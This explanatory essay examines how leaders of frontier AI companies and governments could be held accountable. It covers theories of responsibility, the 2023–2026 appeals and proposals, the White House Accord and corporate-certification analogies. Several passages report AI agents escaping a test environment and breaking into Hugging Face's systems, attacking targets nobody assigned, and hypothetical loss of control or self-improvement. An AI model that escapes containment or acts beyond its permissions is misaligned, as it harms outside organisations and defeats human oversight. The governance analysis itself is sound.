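# Making leaders answer for powerful AI: the calls to act and the institutions that could enforce them

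## What it means for a leader to answer for AI

Since 2023, heads of AI companies, scientists, religious leaders and heads of government have called for someone to take responsibility for governing the most capable AI systems. The demand is easy to agree with because "taking responsibility" can mean passing a law, running a safety test, resigning after an accident or paying damages. Whether it changes what companies and governments do depends mostly on which institutions can question a leader, judge the answer and act on it. States have built such institutions for nuclear power, aviation, banking and weapons. They have only begun to do so for AI, and many of the written commitments are voluntary or are in bills that no legislature has passed.

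### Frontier models and the dangers in dispute

A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable of its time. Current frontier models are general-purpose: a single model can write text and software, answer questions in medicine or law, and carry out tasks on a computer. Such a model learns from data rather than following rules written out by programmers. Its developers feed enormous amounts of data to a large network of simple processing units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them (the model's "weights") to improve the outputs. This takes specialised chips, data and staff. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies build them. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States. DeepSeek, Alibaba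 and Moonshot AI in China also build strong models, as do a handful of firms elsewhere, such as Mistral in France.

A law needs a more precise definition than "most capable", because companies have to know whether it covers them. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) bases its definition on computing power, or "compute". A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning, and a frontier developer is anyone who trains one. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, also starts from compute but sorts developers by spending as well as revenue. Its top tier covers companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety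 and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability alone, with no fixed threshold, and includes the agents and robots that companies build on top of the models.

Compute is easier to measure, but it measures danger only indirectly, and a smaller, more efficient model could be dangerous while staying under the threshold. California's legislators acknowledged this in the law's opening findings and required a yearly review of the definitions from 2027. The House bill would let the official in charge raise the thresholds but not lower them, which is an odd choice if training keeps getting more efficient.

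The debate is about two kinds of danger, people misusing a model and people losing control of one. Cyberattacks are the best-documented misuse. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human help) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and they report that criminals and state-linked attackers already use such tools. The evidence on biological weapons is thinner. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, through testing, that a model would help a novice make such a weapon. It is hard to assess how far practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, would still stop that novice.

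Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems they reviewed lacked the capabilities for this, but their evidence stops before December 2025 and so excludes the 2026 incidents in which AI agents under test broke into outside organisations' systems. A World Internet Conference paper from November 2026 still described the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe as insufficiently understood, while treating criminal misuse as a source of tangible harm now. California's law and the House bill both set the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have helped someone make a weapon such as a biological or nuclear one, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful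 human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

### Duty, blame and liability

The chapter *Hart on Responsibility* discusses a story that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told about a drunken sea captain to show that the word "responsible" has several meanings. As captain, the man was responsible for the ship, a duty that came with the post and applied even when nothing was wrong. He got drunk and the ship sank, and he was responsible for the loss in the sense that he was to blame for what he had done or failed to do. A court could then hold him responsible in the sense of legal liability, and punish him or make him pay, depending on what the law provided.

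These kinds of responsibility often occur separately. An executive can neglect a duty for years without causing any harm. Someone can deserve blame and owe nothing because no law covered what he did. A shipowner who did nothing wrong may still have to pay if the law imposes strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. So when the head of an AI company says "I take responsibility", a listener can reasonably ask which kind is meant. Thompson (2014) observes in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that political leaders who "take responsibility" typically suffer few consequences, and that the gesture often cuts short the search for the people who made the mistakes.

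### Accountability and the five questions

Accountability connects a duty to a consequence. In the standard account, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or even a journalist.

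This is narrower than everyday usage, in which "accountable" is often just praise. In a later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, which is a personal quality, from accountability as a mechanism, which lets a forum call the person to account. A chief executive may be candid and conscientious even if nobody has the power to question her. Only the mechanism matters here, because it has to work on leaders who lack the virtue.

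Under this definition, publishing documents does not count as accountability on its own, because nobody in particular may have the job of reading them and asking questions. Nor does public consultation, which comes before the decision and involves no judgement. Control is broader than accountability, since an order or a financial incentive steers conduct without requiring anyone to explain anything. Licences are a borderline case. Bovens treats accountability as happening after the fact, while a company seeking a licence must justify its model to a regulator before release. But the company is still explaining itself to someone who can refuse, and Bovens counts a forum's power to block a decision among the possible consequences.

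Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include sanctions or only reporting, justifying and debating. Bovens sides with those who think the possibility of a sanction, even if never used, separates being held to account from merely handing over information. He prefers the softer word "consequences" because some forums get results without formal power to punish. As an example of informal consequences, he cites Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner whose public image and career collapsed amid publicity over allegations of nepotism and corruption.

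To sort real arrangements, Bovens asks to whom account is due, who owes it, about what, and why the actor feels bound to give it. Two parts of his definition deserve questions of their own: the information that reaches the forum, and the consequences. His "why" then folds into the matter of consequences, because the difference between a legal obligation and a voluntary one appears when the actor stops cooperating. That gives five questions to put to any mechanism:

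- **Who answers?** A company, a named officer, a ministry or a minister.
- **For what?** For following a procedure, for the truth of a statement, or for the harm itself. These are very different burdens.
- **To whom?** Bovens lists political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums. They apply different standards, so an actor facing several can satisfy one and fail another.
- **On what evidence?** A forum that sees only what the actor chooses to show it cannot judge much. This is a weak spot in practice: of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference authors assessed, fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.
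- **With what consequence?** A fine, a lost licence, a dismissal, a prison term, bad press, or nothing.

Bovens had public bodies in mind, chiefly those of the European Union. In a democracy, voters delegate power through a chain that ends with public officials, and those who receive power at each step owe an explanation to those who delegated it. Without such a chain, a private company answers to its directors, shareholders, customers and the ordinary courts, and to any other forum only if a legislature has created one.

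### The problem of many hands

Even with a forum in place, it can be hard to decide who should answer for a harm. Suppose a company is about to release a new model. Its engineers find that a persistent user can get it to write working attack code for hospital computer systems. They recommend two more months of work but cannot delay the launch. The chief executive sees a two-page summary in which a manager calls the risk "within tolerance", and she keeps the launch date because a competitor is close behind. The board approved the launch plan in the spring and never asked for test results. The cloud provider that rents out the computers running the model has a contract that lets it cut off customers who break the law, but this company has not broken any. The technology minister knew the release was coming, had no legal power to stop it, and told parliament that the companies were dealing with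 the risk. Four months later, a criminal group uses the model to shut down a dozen hospitals.

Each person involved can truthfully describe their own part and still point to someone else as responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. His *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) criticises the two usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole. He argues that both distort responsibility, and that it is better to ask what each person caused and whether they acted willingly.

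Bovens identifies four strategies a forum can use, and the hospital case shows the drawbacks of each. The forum can hold the company answerable as a single body, so that it doesn't have to work out who knew what. Thompson objects that if only the organisation answers, its members are all equally to blame or all excused, which puts the engineers who gave the warning in the same position as the manager who buried it. The forum can instead make the chief executive answer for everything below her, which is clear and quick but may punish her for something her staff kept from her. It can hold any member answerable for the whole, which Bovens thinks is fair only in special circumstances, such as in small bodies that decide together; a board of directors might qualify. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, which is the fairest strategy but needs the most evidence, since somebody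 has to obtain the drafts of that two-page summary. All four strategies work inside one organisation, so none of them by itself reaches the cloud provider or the minister.

Some philosophers think the difficulty is overstated. Braham and van Hees (2009) argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that writers on the subject declare shortfalls in individual responsibility too quickly, mainly because of the method they use. Thompson partly agrees. It may be impossible to say who caused the hospital shutdowns, but it is probably possible to say who took the warning out of the summary. He also makes it hard for executives to plead ignorance. They can be blamed for a lapse they did not foresee, because some kinds of failure are so common in organisations that any competent official should guard against them. But he thinks that even after everyone has received a fair share of blame, the harm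 may still be larger than all the shares together.

Thompson proposes naming the people responsible in advance. After a failure, an independent inquiry should work out which mistakes were personal and which came from the structure. Specific individuals should then be assigned to oversee that structure, so that everyone knows whom to blame next time if they neglect it. Thompson tests the idea on real inquiries. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 named no culprits, for fear of splitting along party lines, and wrote of a "failure of imagination" instead. Its report therefore did not show which offices had failed and needed redesigning. The commission on the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, whose membership was less political, traced the blowout to a series of identifiable mistakes. Thompson admits that it is ironic to address the problem of too many hands by adding more, though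 the added people would have precisely defined jobs.

### Leaders, promises and enforceable duties

A leader here is someone who can approve or stop the release of a frontier model, or change the rules under which others do so. That covers chief executives and company directors, ministers (including American cabinet secretaries), legislators, and presidents and prime ministers. It excludes engineers, who have much of the evidence but seldom make the decision, and the scientists and religious figures who have called for action, who can only persuade. Chief executives answer to their boards, directors to shareholders and sometimes to courts, ministers in parliamentary systems to parliament, and legislators to voters every few years.

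Any leader can make a promise. Suppose a chief executive says in an interview that her company will never release a dangerous model. She has more or less said who will act. But she decides what "dangerous" means, the audience has no right to question her further, the only evidence is what the company publishes, and the worst consequence of a breach is embarrassment. Embarrassment can matter, and Bovens allows that people sometimes bind themselves voluntarily and that bad publicity counts as a consequence. But whoever made the promise can also withdraw it, most likely when keeping it becomes expensive. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as voluntary. Under the accord, the companies "will aim to" have board committees review their compliance by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US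 administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Politicians' promises have the same weakness. A head of government who promises a law binds nobody until legislators vote for it, and a successor can drop the plan. A minister who promises parliament that she will act can at least expect parliament to call her back.

A duty differs from a promise because someone else can insist that it be kept. California's law shows how a promise can become a duty. Developers had been voluntarily publishing safety frameworks, written policies on which dangers they test for and what they do about them. The law requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework, forbids materially false statements about their compliance, and attaches civil penalties. Each developer still writes much of its own framework, including the thresholds at which it treats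 a model as dangerous, and can change the text if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The U.S. House bill would narrow this freedom by having a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for the frameworks. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), and developers don't have to meet those requirements unless Congress passes it.

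## The calls on leaders from 2023 to 2026 and what they ask

Since 2023, scientists, employees, company chiefs and heads of government have signed a series of appeals about frontier AI. Most signatories described the danger carefully but left open who should deal with it. They also tended to address somebody else: employees wrote to the U.S. government, state legislators wrote to companies, and prime ministers wrote to companies and to one another. In 2026 a few authors went further and set out what a developer should have to do, and what an authority should be able to do if the developer refuses.

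### From the pause letter to the superintelligence statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories, who included Elon Musk, wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. They also wrote, in Longterm Wiki's copy of the letter, that decisions such as whether to build minds that might replace us "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". The laboratories carried on training, and no government imposed a moratorium.

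In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published the next appeal, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed. They gave up little by signing, because the statement did not commit them or anyone else to do anything.

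In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of the same three companies made a more practical request. They asked the companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risk. The Hill reported their argument that, without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable, but confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, which suggests they did not feel free to speak openly.

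In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including scientists and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It asked governments to reach an international agreement, with enforcement, by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. Few other appeals have set a calendar date.

A month later, the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and "strong public buy-in". Over 50,000 people signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Before a regulator could apply those conditions, someone would have to decide how many scientists make a consensus, how to measure public support, and which body could lift the ban.

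In the institute's polling at the time, 64% of Americans agreed with this position and 5% supported the status quo. That suggests wide support for caution, although the institute was polling on its own proposal. Legislators also can't tell from general support for a ban whether voters want licences, audits or something else.

### Employees and company chiefs ask for a slower pace

Pope Leo XIV addressed AI in an encyclical in May 2026, and company chiefs raised it with heads of government at the G7 summit in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also from June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

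Anthropic published a proposal for regulation alongside the essay that was much more specific than the earlier appeals. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company wanted qualified outsiders to test the most capable models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could block or withdraw a model. The rules would apply to developers that train with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have 15 days to report a serious security incident. Until then, Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws like California's. Amodei said such laws were no longer enough, citing the effect of Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos Preview, on cybersecurity.

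In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. The following week more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They argued that no company or country could realistically slow down alone, and asked the U.S. government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow the whole field.

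The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one. Daniel Eth, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to the back of it.

The letter had prominent signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. But only a small share of the labs' employees signed. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a rough count based on LinkedIn headcounts, which found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Of the 1,134 people on the list that akrolsmir (2026) copied on launch day in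 *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 were anonymous. The letter was also not purely a message from staff, since Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence would probably be fatal, complained that the wording was too soft. "Emerging risks" could mean today's models escaping from tests or future machines displacing humanity. Mowshowitz accepts that the ambiguity was deliberate and defends it as necessary to get so many signatures. The drawback is that the U.S. government could meet the request by funding a research programme.

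On 4 September the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws published their own letter, hosted by the New York State Assembly (2026). They called on the laboratories to work together and argued that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. They appealed to the companies even though they had already passed laws. A state can impose duties on a developer, but it has no obvious way to make several developers slow down together, especially developers abroad.

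Eight days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the slowdown itself. He had thought the 2023 pause "made little sense" because researchers would have learned little in the extra time from models too weak to act coherently on their own or to deceive anyone. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets that nobody had given them. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

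Amodei wanted each frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's, and he committed Anthropic to this at once. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Such an agreement would need government support, since antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. He wanted democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as well.

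Amodei's competitors only partly supported his proposal. Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and also promised to admit evaluators, but he said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Musk, whose company also develops frontier models, wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back releases would do little about Amodei's main worry, which is what companies do with powerful models before release.

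### Heads of government and the Security Council

On 21 September the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched a joint statement with twenty other political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), barely a page long, asks companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks members of the United Nations to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when models reach certain levels of capability.

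The word "mandatory" is odd here because it appears in the request to companies, whose own rules are only promises. The signatories and their parliaments could make testing compulsory, but the text contains no promise to legislate. The statement is not binding, sets no capability thresholds and creates no agency, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The first list of signatories did not include the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The strongest developers are based in the United States and China.

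Two days later, Amodei and Altman addressed the UN Security Council at a meeting that France had convened. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Altman warned, "We could lose control of the future to AI," and that both men asked states to set safeguards. Amodei was more specific and asked for agreement that AI must not build biological weapons, ways to verify what models can do, and common standards for testing them for misuse and loss of control.

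Britain and France had not signed the leaders' statement, but their foreign ministers supported regulation in the Council. Ed Miliband, for Britain, said the companies were admitting, rightly, that preventing disaster could not be left to them. He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to constrain it with new global governance. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against technological cliques that force other countries to take sides.

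The Future of Life Institute welcomed these speeches but considered them far too weak. In *Statement*, its head, Anthony Aguirre (2026), called on every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, to halt work on AI that improves itself, and to bar companies from the market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements. He also wanted executives to face criminal liability if their systems cause significant harm.

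### Two proposals on one day in November

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that companies should no longer set the pace on their own. As Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises it, the law would cover companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. A government body or government-authorised third party would test and audit them. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, or fell short of the safety standard for its level of capability, the authorities could block its training, internal use or release.

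The most unusual part is a waiting period of roughly 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to improve the next generation, if that model is much more capable than the last. The agency in charge could extend the wait. The purpose is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their successors without human involvement. Human researchers would have time to study each model before developers used it to build another.

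OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. They also called for developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold of capability. They suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. That would at least give outsiders a number to check, although danger does not necessarily increase in proportion to how well a model predicts text. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). He and Brockman did not say who would enforce the limits.

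### Which appeals contain a mechanism

The table compares the main appeals. "None" means that the signatories named no deadline or no consequence.

| Appeal | Addressed to | Requested act | Deadline | Consequence for ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Laboratories | Stop training systems beyond GPT-4 for at least six months | Immediately | Government moratorium |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Nobody in particular | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | None | None |
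| AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Governments | Agree on what AI must never do | End of 2026 | Enforcement, with details left to governments |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Nobody in particular | Ban development until scientists and the public support it | None | None |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | U.S. government | Require outside tests and disclosure | None for passing the law | Agency blocks or withdraws the model |
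| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | U.S. government | Support work on ways to slow the field | None | None |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Developers and governments | Admit evaluators; coordinate the pace | None | Left to governments |
| Leaders' statement, September 2026 | Companies, governments, UN members | Test models, share incident reports, explore a new institution | None | None |
| Aguirre, September 2026 | Every country | License developers; halt self-improving AI | Immediately | Criminal liability, exclusion from the market |
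| Amodei, November 2026 | U.S. legislators | Pass a law with tests, audits and waiting periods | None for passing the law | Authorities block training, use or release |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Frontier developers | Limit superintelligence; prove safeguards at each threshold | None | None |

Amodei's November outline comes closest to answering all five questions about accountability, though he is an executive who cannot pass laws. Under it, the developer answers to a public authority for assessing its risks and meeting a safety standard. The evidence comes from tests, audits and embedded evaluators, and the consequence is that the authority can stop the model. The leaders' statement, which came from people who run governments, is vaguer. It covers who must answer and for what, and partly covers evidence, but it names no forum with power over a company and no consequence.

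Even Amodei's outline puts the burden on the company as a whole. Aguirre goes further by proposing personal penalties for executives, but the law would need to define "significant harm" much more tightly before a court could convict anyone of causing it.

### The dispute over motives

Many critics suspect that company chiefs want rules that suit them. Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, welcomed Amodei's September appeal but thought it might be a self-serving attempt to prevent government regulation. She asked who would select the embedded evaluators, and why a body under the industry's control should make decisions affecting all of humanity. She argued that the duty of care belongs to governments, and that a government that fails to act commits a worse offence than a negligent company. She wanted governments to call the slowdown, partly because people would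 trust it more, and to use the time to build an independent oversight institution.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, makes a similar point about money. Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed to slow it down, had just had two profitable quarters in a row, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that applies to every company is easiest on the one already ahead. Amodei's own wording gives Karpf some support, since he wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

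The November essay answers part of this criticism. As the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes, it came out after Anthropic's share sale and shortly before Democrats were due to take control of Congress, so its timing can still be read cynically. But its proposals fit poorly with an attempt to avoid regulation. Amodei wants a public authority that could block Anthropic's models. He also opposes broad preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, and wants the federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. He rejects the idea that a company that follows the rules should be shielded from lawsuits, in passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

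Ramos's criticism therefore applies mainly to the September plan for coordination between companies, which would give the companies most of the control. Karpf's worry about the leader's advantage applies to both versions. It gives legislators a reason to write the details themselves, but it doesn't show that the waiting period is a bad idea.

### The other objections

Some opponents think the people calling for action overstate the danger. Amodei concedes that the Hugging Face incident is easy to dismiss, since nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This assumes that capabilities keep growing quickly and that the agents' behaviour does not improve. The larger claims are also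 personal judgements. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing the human race by the end of the decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. There is no record of past cases against which to check such an estimate.

But most of the requests don't depend on it. Reporting incidents, testing models before release, and preparing for a slowdown that may never be needed would be worth doing even if the probability were much lower. A ban on superintelligence or a halt to self-improving AI would forgo far more benefit if the danger turned out to be small, so it needs stronger evidence.

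President Trump's main stated reason for refusing a slowdown is competition. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that he replied to Amodei, "Whoever wins AI wins." The Jakarta Post reports that he also vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, and at the United Nations he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The fear is that restraint in the United States would hand the lead to China. In China, the *Global Times* read Amodei's appeal as an attempt to hold China back through technological barriers and a monopoly on regulation. Each side suspects that the other would gain from restraint, which makes it hard to begin an agreement.

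Amodei replies that the United States should keep its export controls on AI technology while it seeks an agreement with China, and that the US lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, adds that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less capable American models to draw on. This is true only to the extent that Chinese developers depend on American work. Under those conditions, a short delay would probably reduce the US lead only slightly, but a slowdown lasting years would need China's agreement.

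The employees answer the objection that the companies could just stop by describing a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company might prefer a slower race but whichever slows down first loses ground to the rest. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost", and Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for a law. Competition therefore does not rule out restraint, but it seems to limit how much a company will give up on its own. Anthropic released two new frontier models in November, between Amodei's first and second calls for a slower pace.

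## Duties of named executives and company boards

The White House responded to the September appeals with one page of voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new official term for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

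Named executives signed the Accord, and it gives company boards a role, but it places no legal duty on either. Older laws on accounts, banking, food safety and company directors do impose legal duties, and their record gives some idea of how much difference such duties make.

### The Accord's four layers and first deadlines

Each company that signed the accord is supposed to build four layers of control. Its staff monitor what a model can do and how it behaves during training and use, particularly around cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and make sure it does not hack into other systems. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all three and is to "ensure any issues identified are remediated", according to the wording reproduced in The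 Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

The Accord left the dates open until officials met the companies on 3 December. According to a White House statement quoted by CNA (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for the controls by 31 December. They "committed" to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, but will only "aim" to have the board committee, which could overrule a chief executive, meet by that date.

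Some of this work had already begun. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and linked the agreements to the Accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Nvidia lost its signatory when Huang resigned as chief executive in November, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Board Forms National Security, Export Control Panel* (2026), and the board committee that Nvidia then created deals with export controls rather than model safety.

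The Accord does poorly on the five questions. It assigns duties to companies, and the only individuals with duties of their own are the members of the board committee. Companies are responsible for having controls and fixing the problems they find, but the Accord doesn't define adequate control, so a company that looks less carefully will have fewer problems to fix. The reports go only to the committee, because no public body has a right to them. The evidence comes from employees and an auditor hired by the company, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common testing method.

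The Accord also includes no penalty. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But the companies have no right to see one another's reports. They have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and even that could raise antitrust concerns (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*).

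A company that breaks a public promise could also be sued for misleading people. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public with assurances about monitoring and secure test environments. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has yet tested the allegations. If the state's argument succeeds, breaking public commitments will become riskier, and companies will have a reason to word them loosely. The complaint names no executive as a defendant, only OpenAI's foundation, its business arm and a hundred placeholders for parties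 not yet identified.

### Signing the accounts

The energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed in 2001 and 2002 after accounting frauds that their top executives claimed not to have known about. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, partly to make that excuse harder to use.

Under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must each sign a statement with every annual and quarterly report. They certify that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false or misleading statement, and that the accounts fairly present the company's condition. They also certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have designed those controls so that important information reaches them, and have recently evaluated whether the controls work. They must tell the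 auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud by managers or by staff with a significant role in the controls.

An executive who signs a false statement cannot easily claim that someone else was responsible for the accounts. He can still claim that his staff deceived him, but the part about controls lets investigators ask what he did to make sure the information would reach him.

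Section 906 adds a second, shorter certificate with criminal penalties. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it does not comply faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. Doing so wilfully raises the maximums to twenty years and $5 million.

Prosecutors rarely convict executives of falsely certifying company accounts. Their first major case was against Richard Scrushy, chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, which had overstated its earnings by billions of dollars. Five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, and several testified that he knew about the fraud. Scrushy said they had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. False-certification claims appear more often in civil cases, usually alongside a fraud charge that the government could have brought anyway.

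Companies changed their conduct after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but not entirely in the way Congress wanted. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that they manipulated their profits less through accounting judgements and more through real decisions, such as cutting research spending to meet a target. Those decisions are harder to challenge, and no certificate covers them. The Act also changed auditing and much else, so nobody can credit executives' signatures with the whole effect. An AI developer might respond in the same way, by moving risky work out of whatever its chief executive has to certify.

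### Naming the responsible manager in advance

After the 2008 financial crisis, people in Britain complained that banks had failed and hardly any senior bankers had been held responsible. Committees had made the decisions, so regulators could not trace failures to individuals. The Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016 for banks and later spread to most of the financial industry, establishes which senior manager is responsible for each area before anything goes wrong.

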